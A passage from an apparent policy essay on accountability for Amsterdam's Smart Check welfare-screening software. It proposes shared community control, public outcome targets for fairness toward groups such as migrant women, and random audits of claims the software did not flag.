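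The substantive approach can fail too. A city could hold meetings, publish a statement about its team's social position and then launch the software unchanged. If Amsterdam's Participation Council had shared control of Smart Check, as Vethman and colleagues recommend for affected communities, officials could not have overruled its objections so easily.

The city could make failure visible by publishing its targets before the launch. It might promise that no one with a correct claim will lose more than a week's income, that migrant women will face at most 1.25 times as many needless investigations per person as others, and that it will withdraw the software if it misses either target after six months. Checking those promises would require the kind of subgroup figures that Kong considers too narrow, but these figures would cover what happened to people as well as what the software predicted.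 The city would also have to follow up a random sample of claims that the software had not flagged. Otherwise it would not know how many people were claiming correctly.
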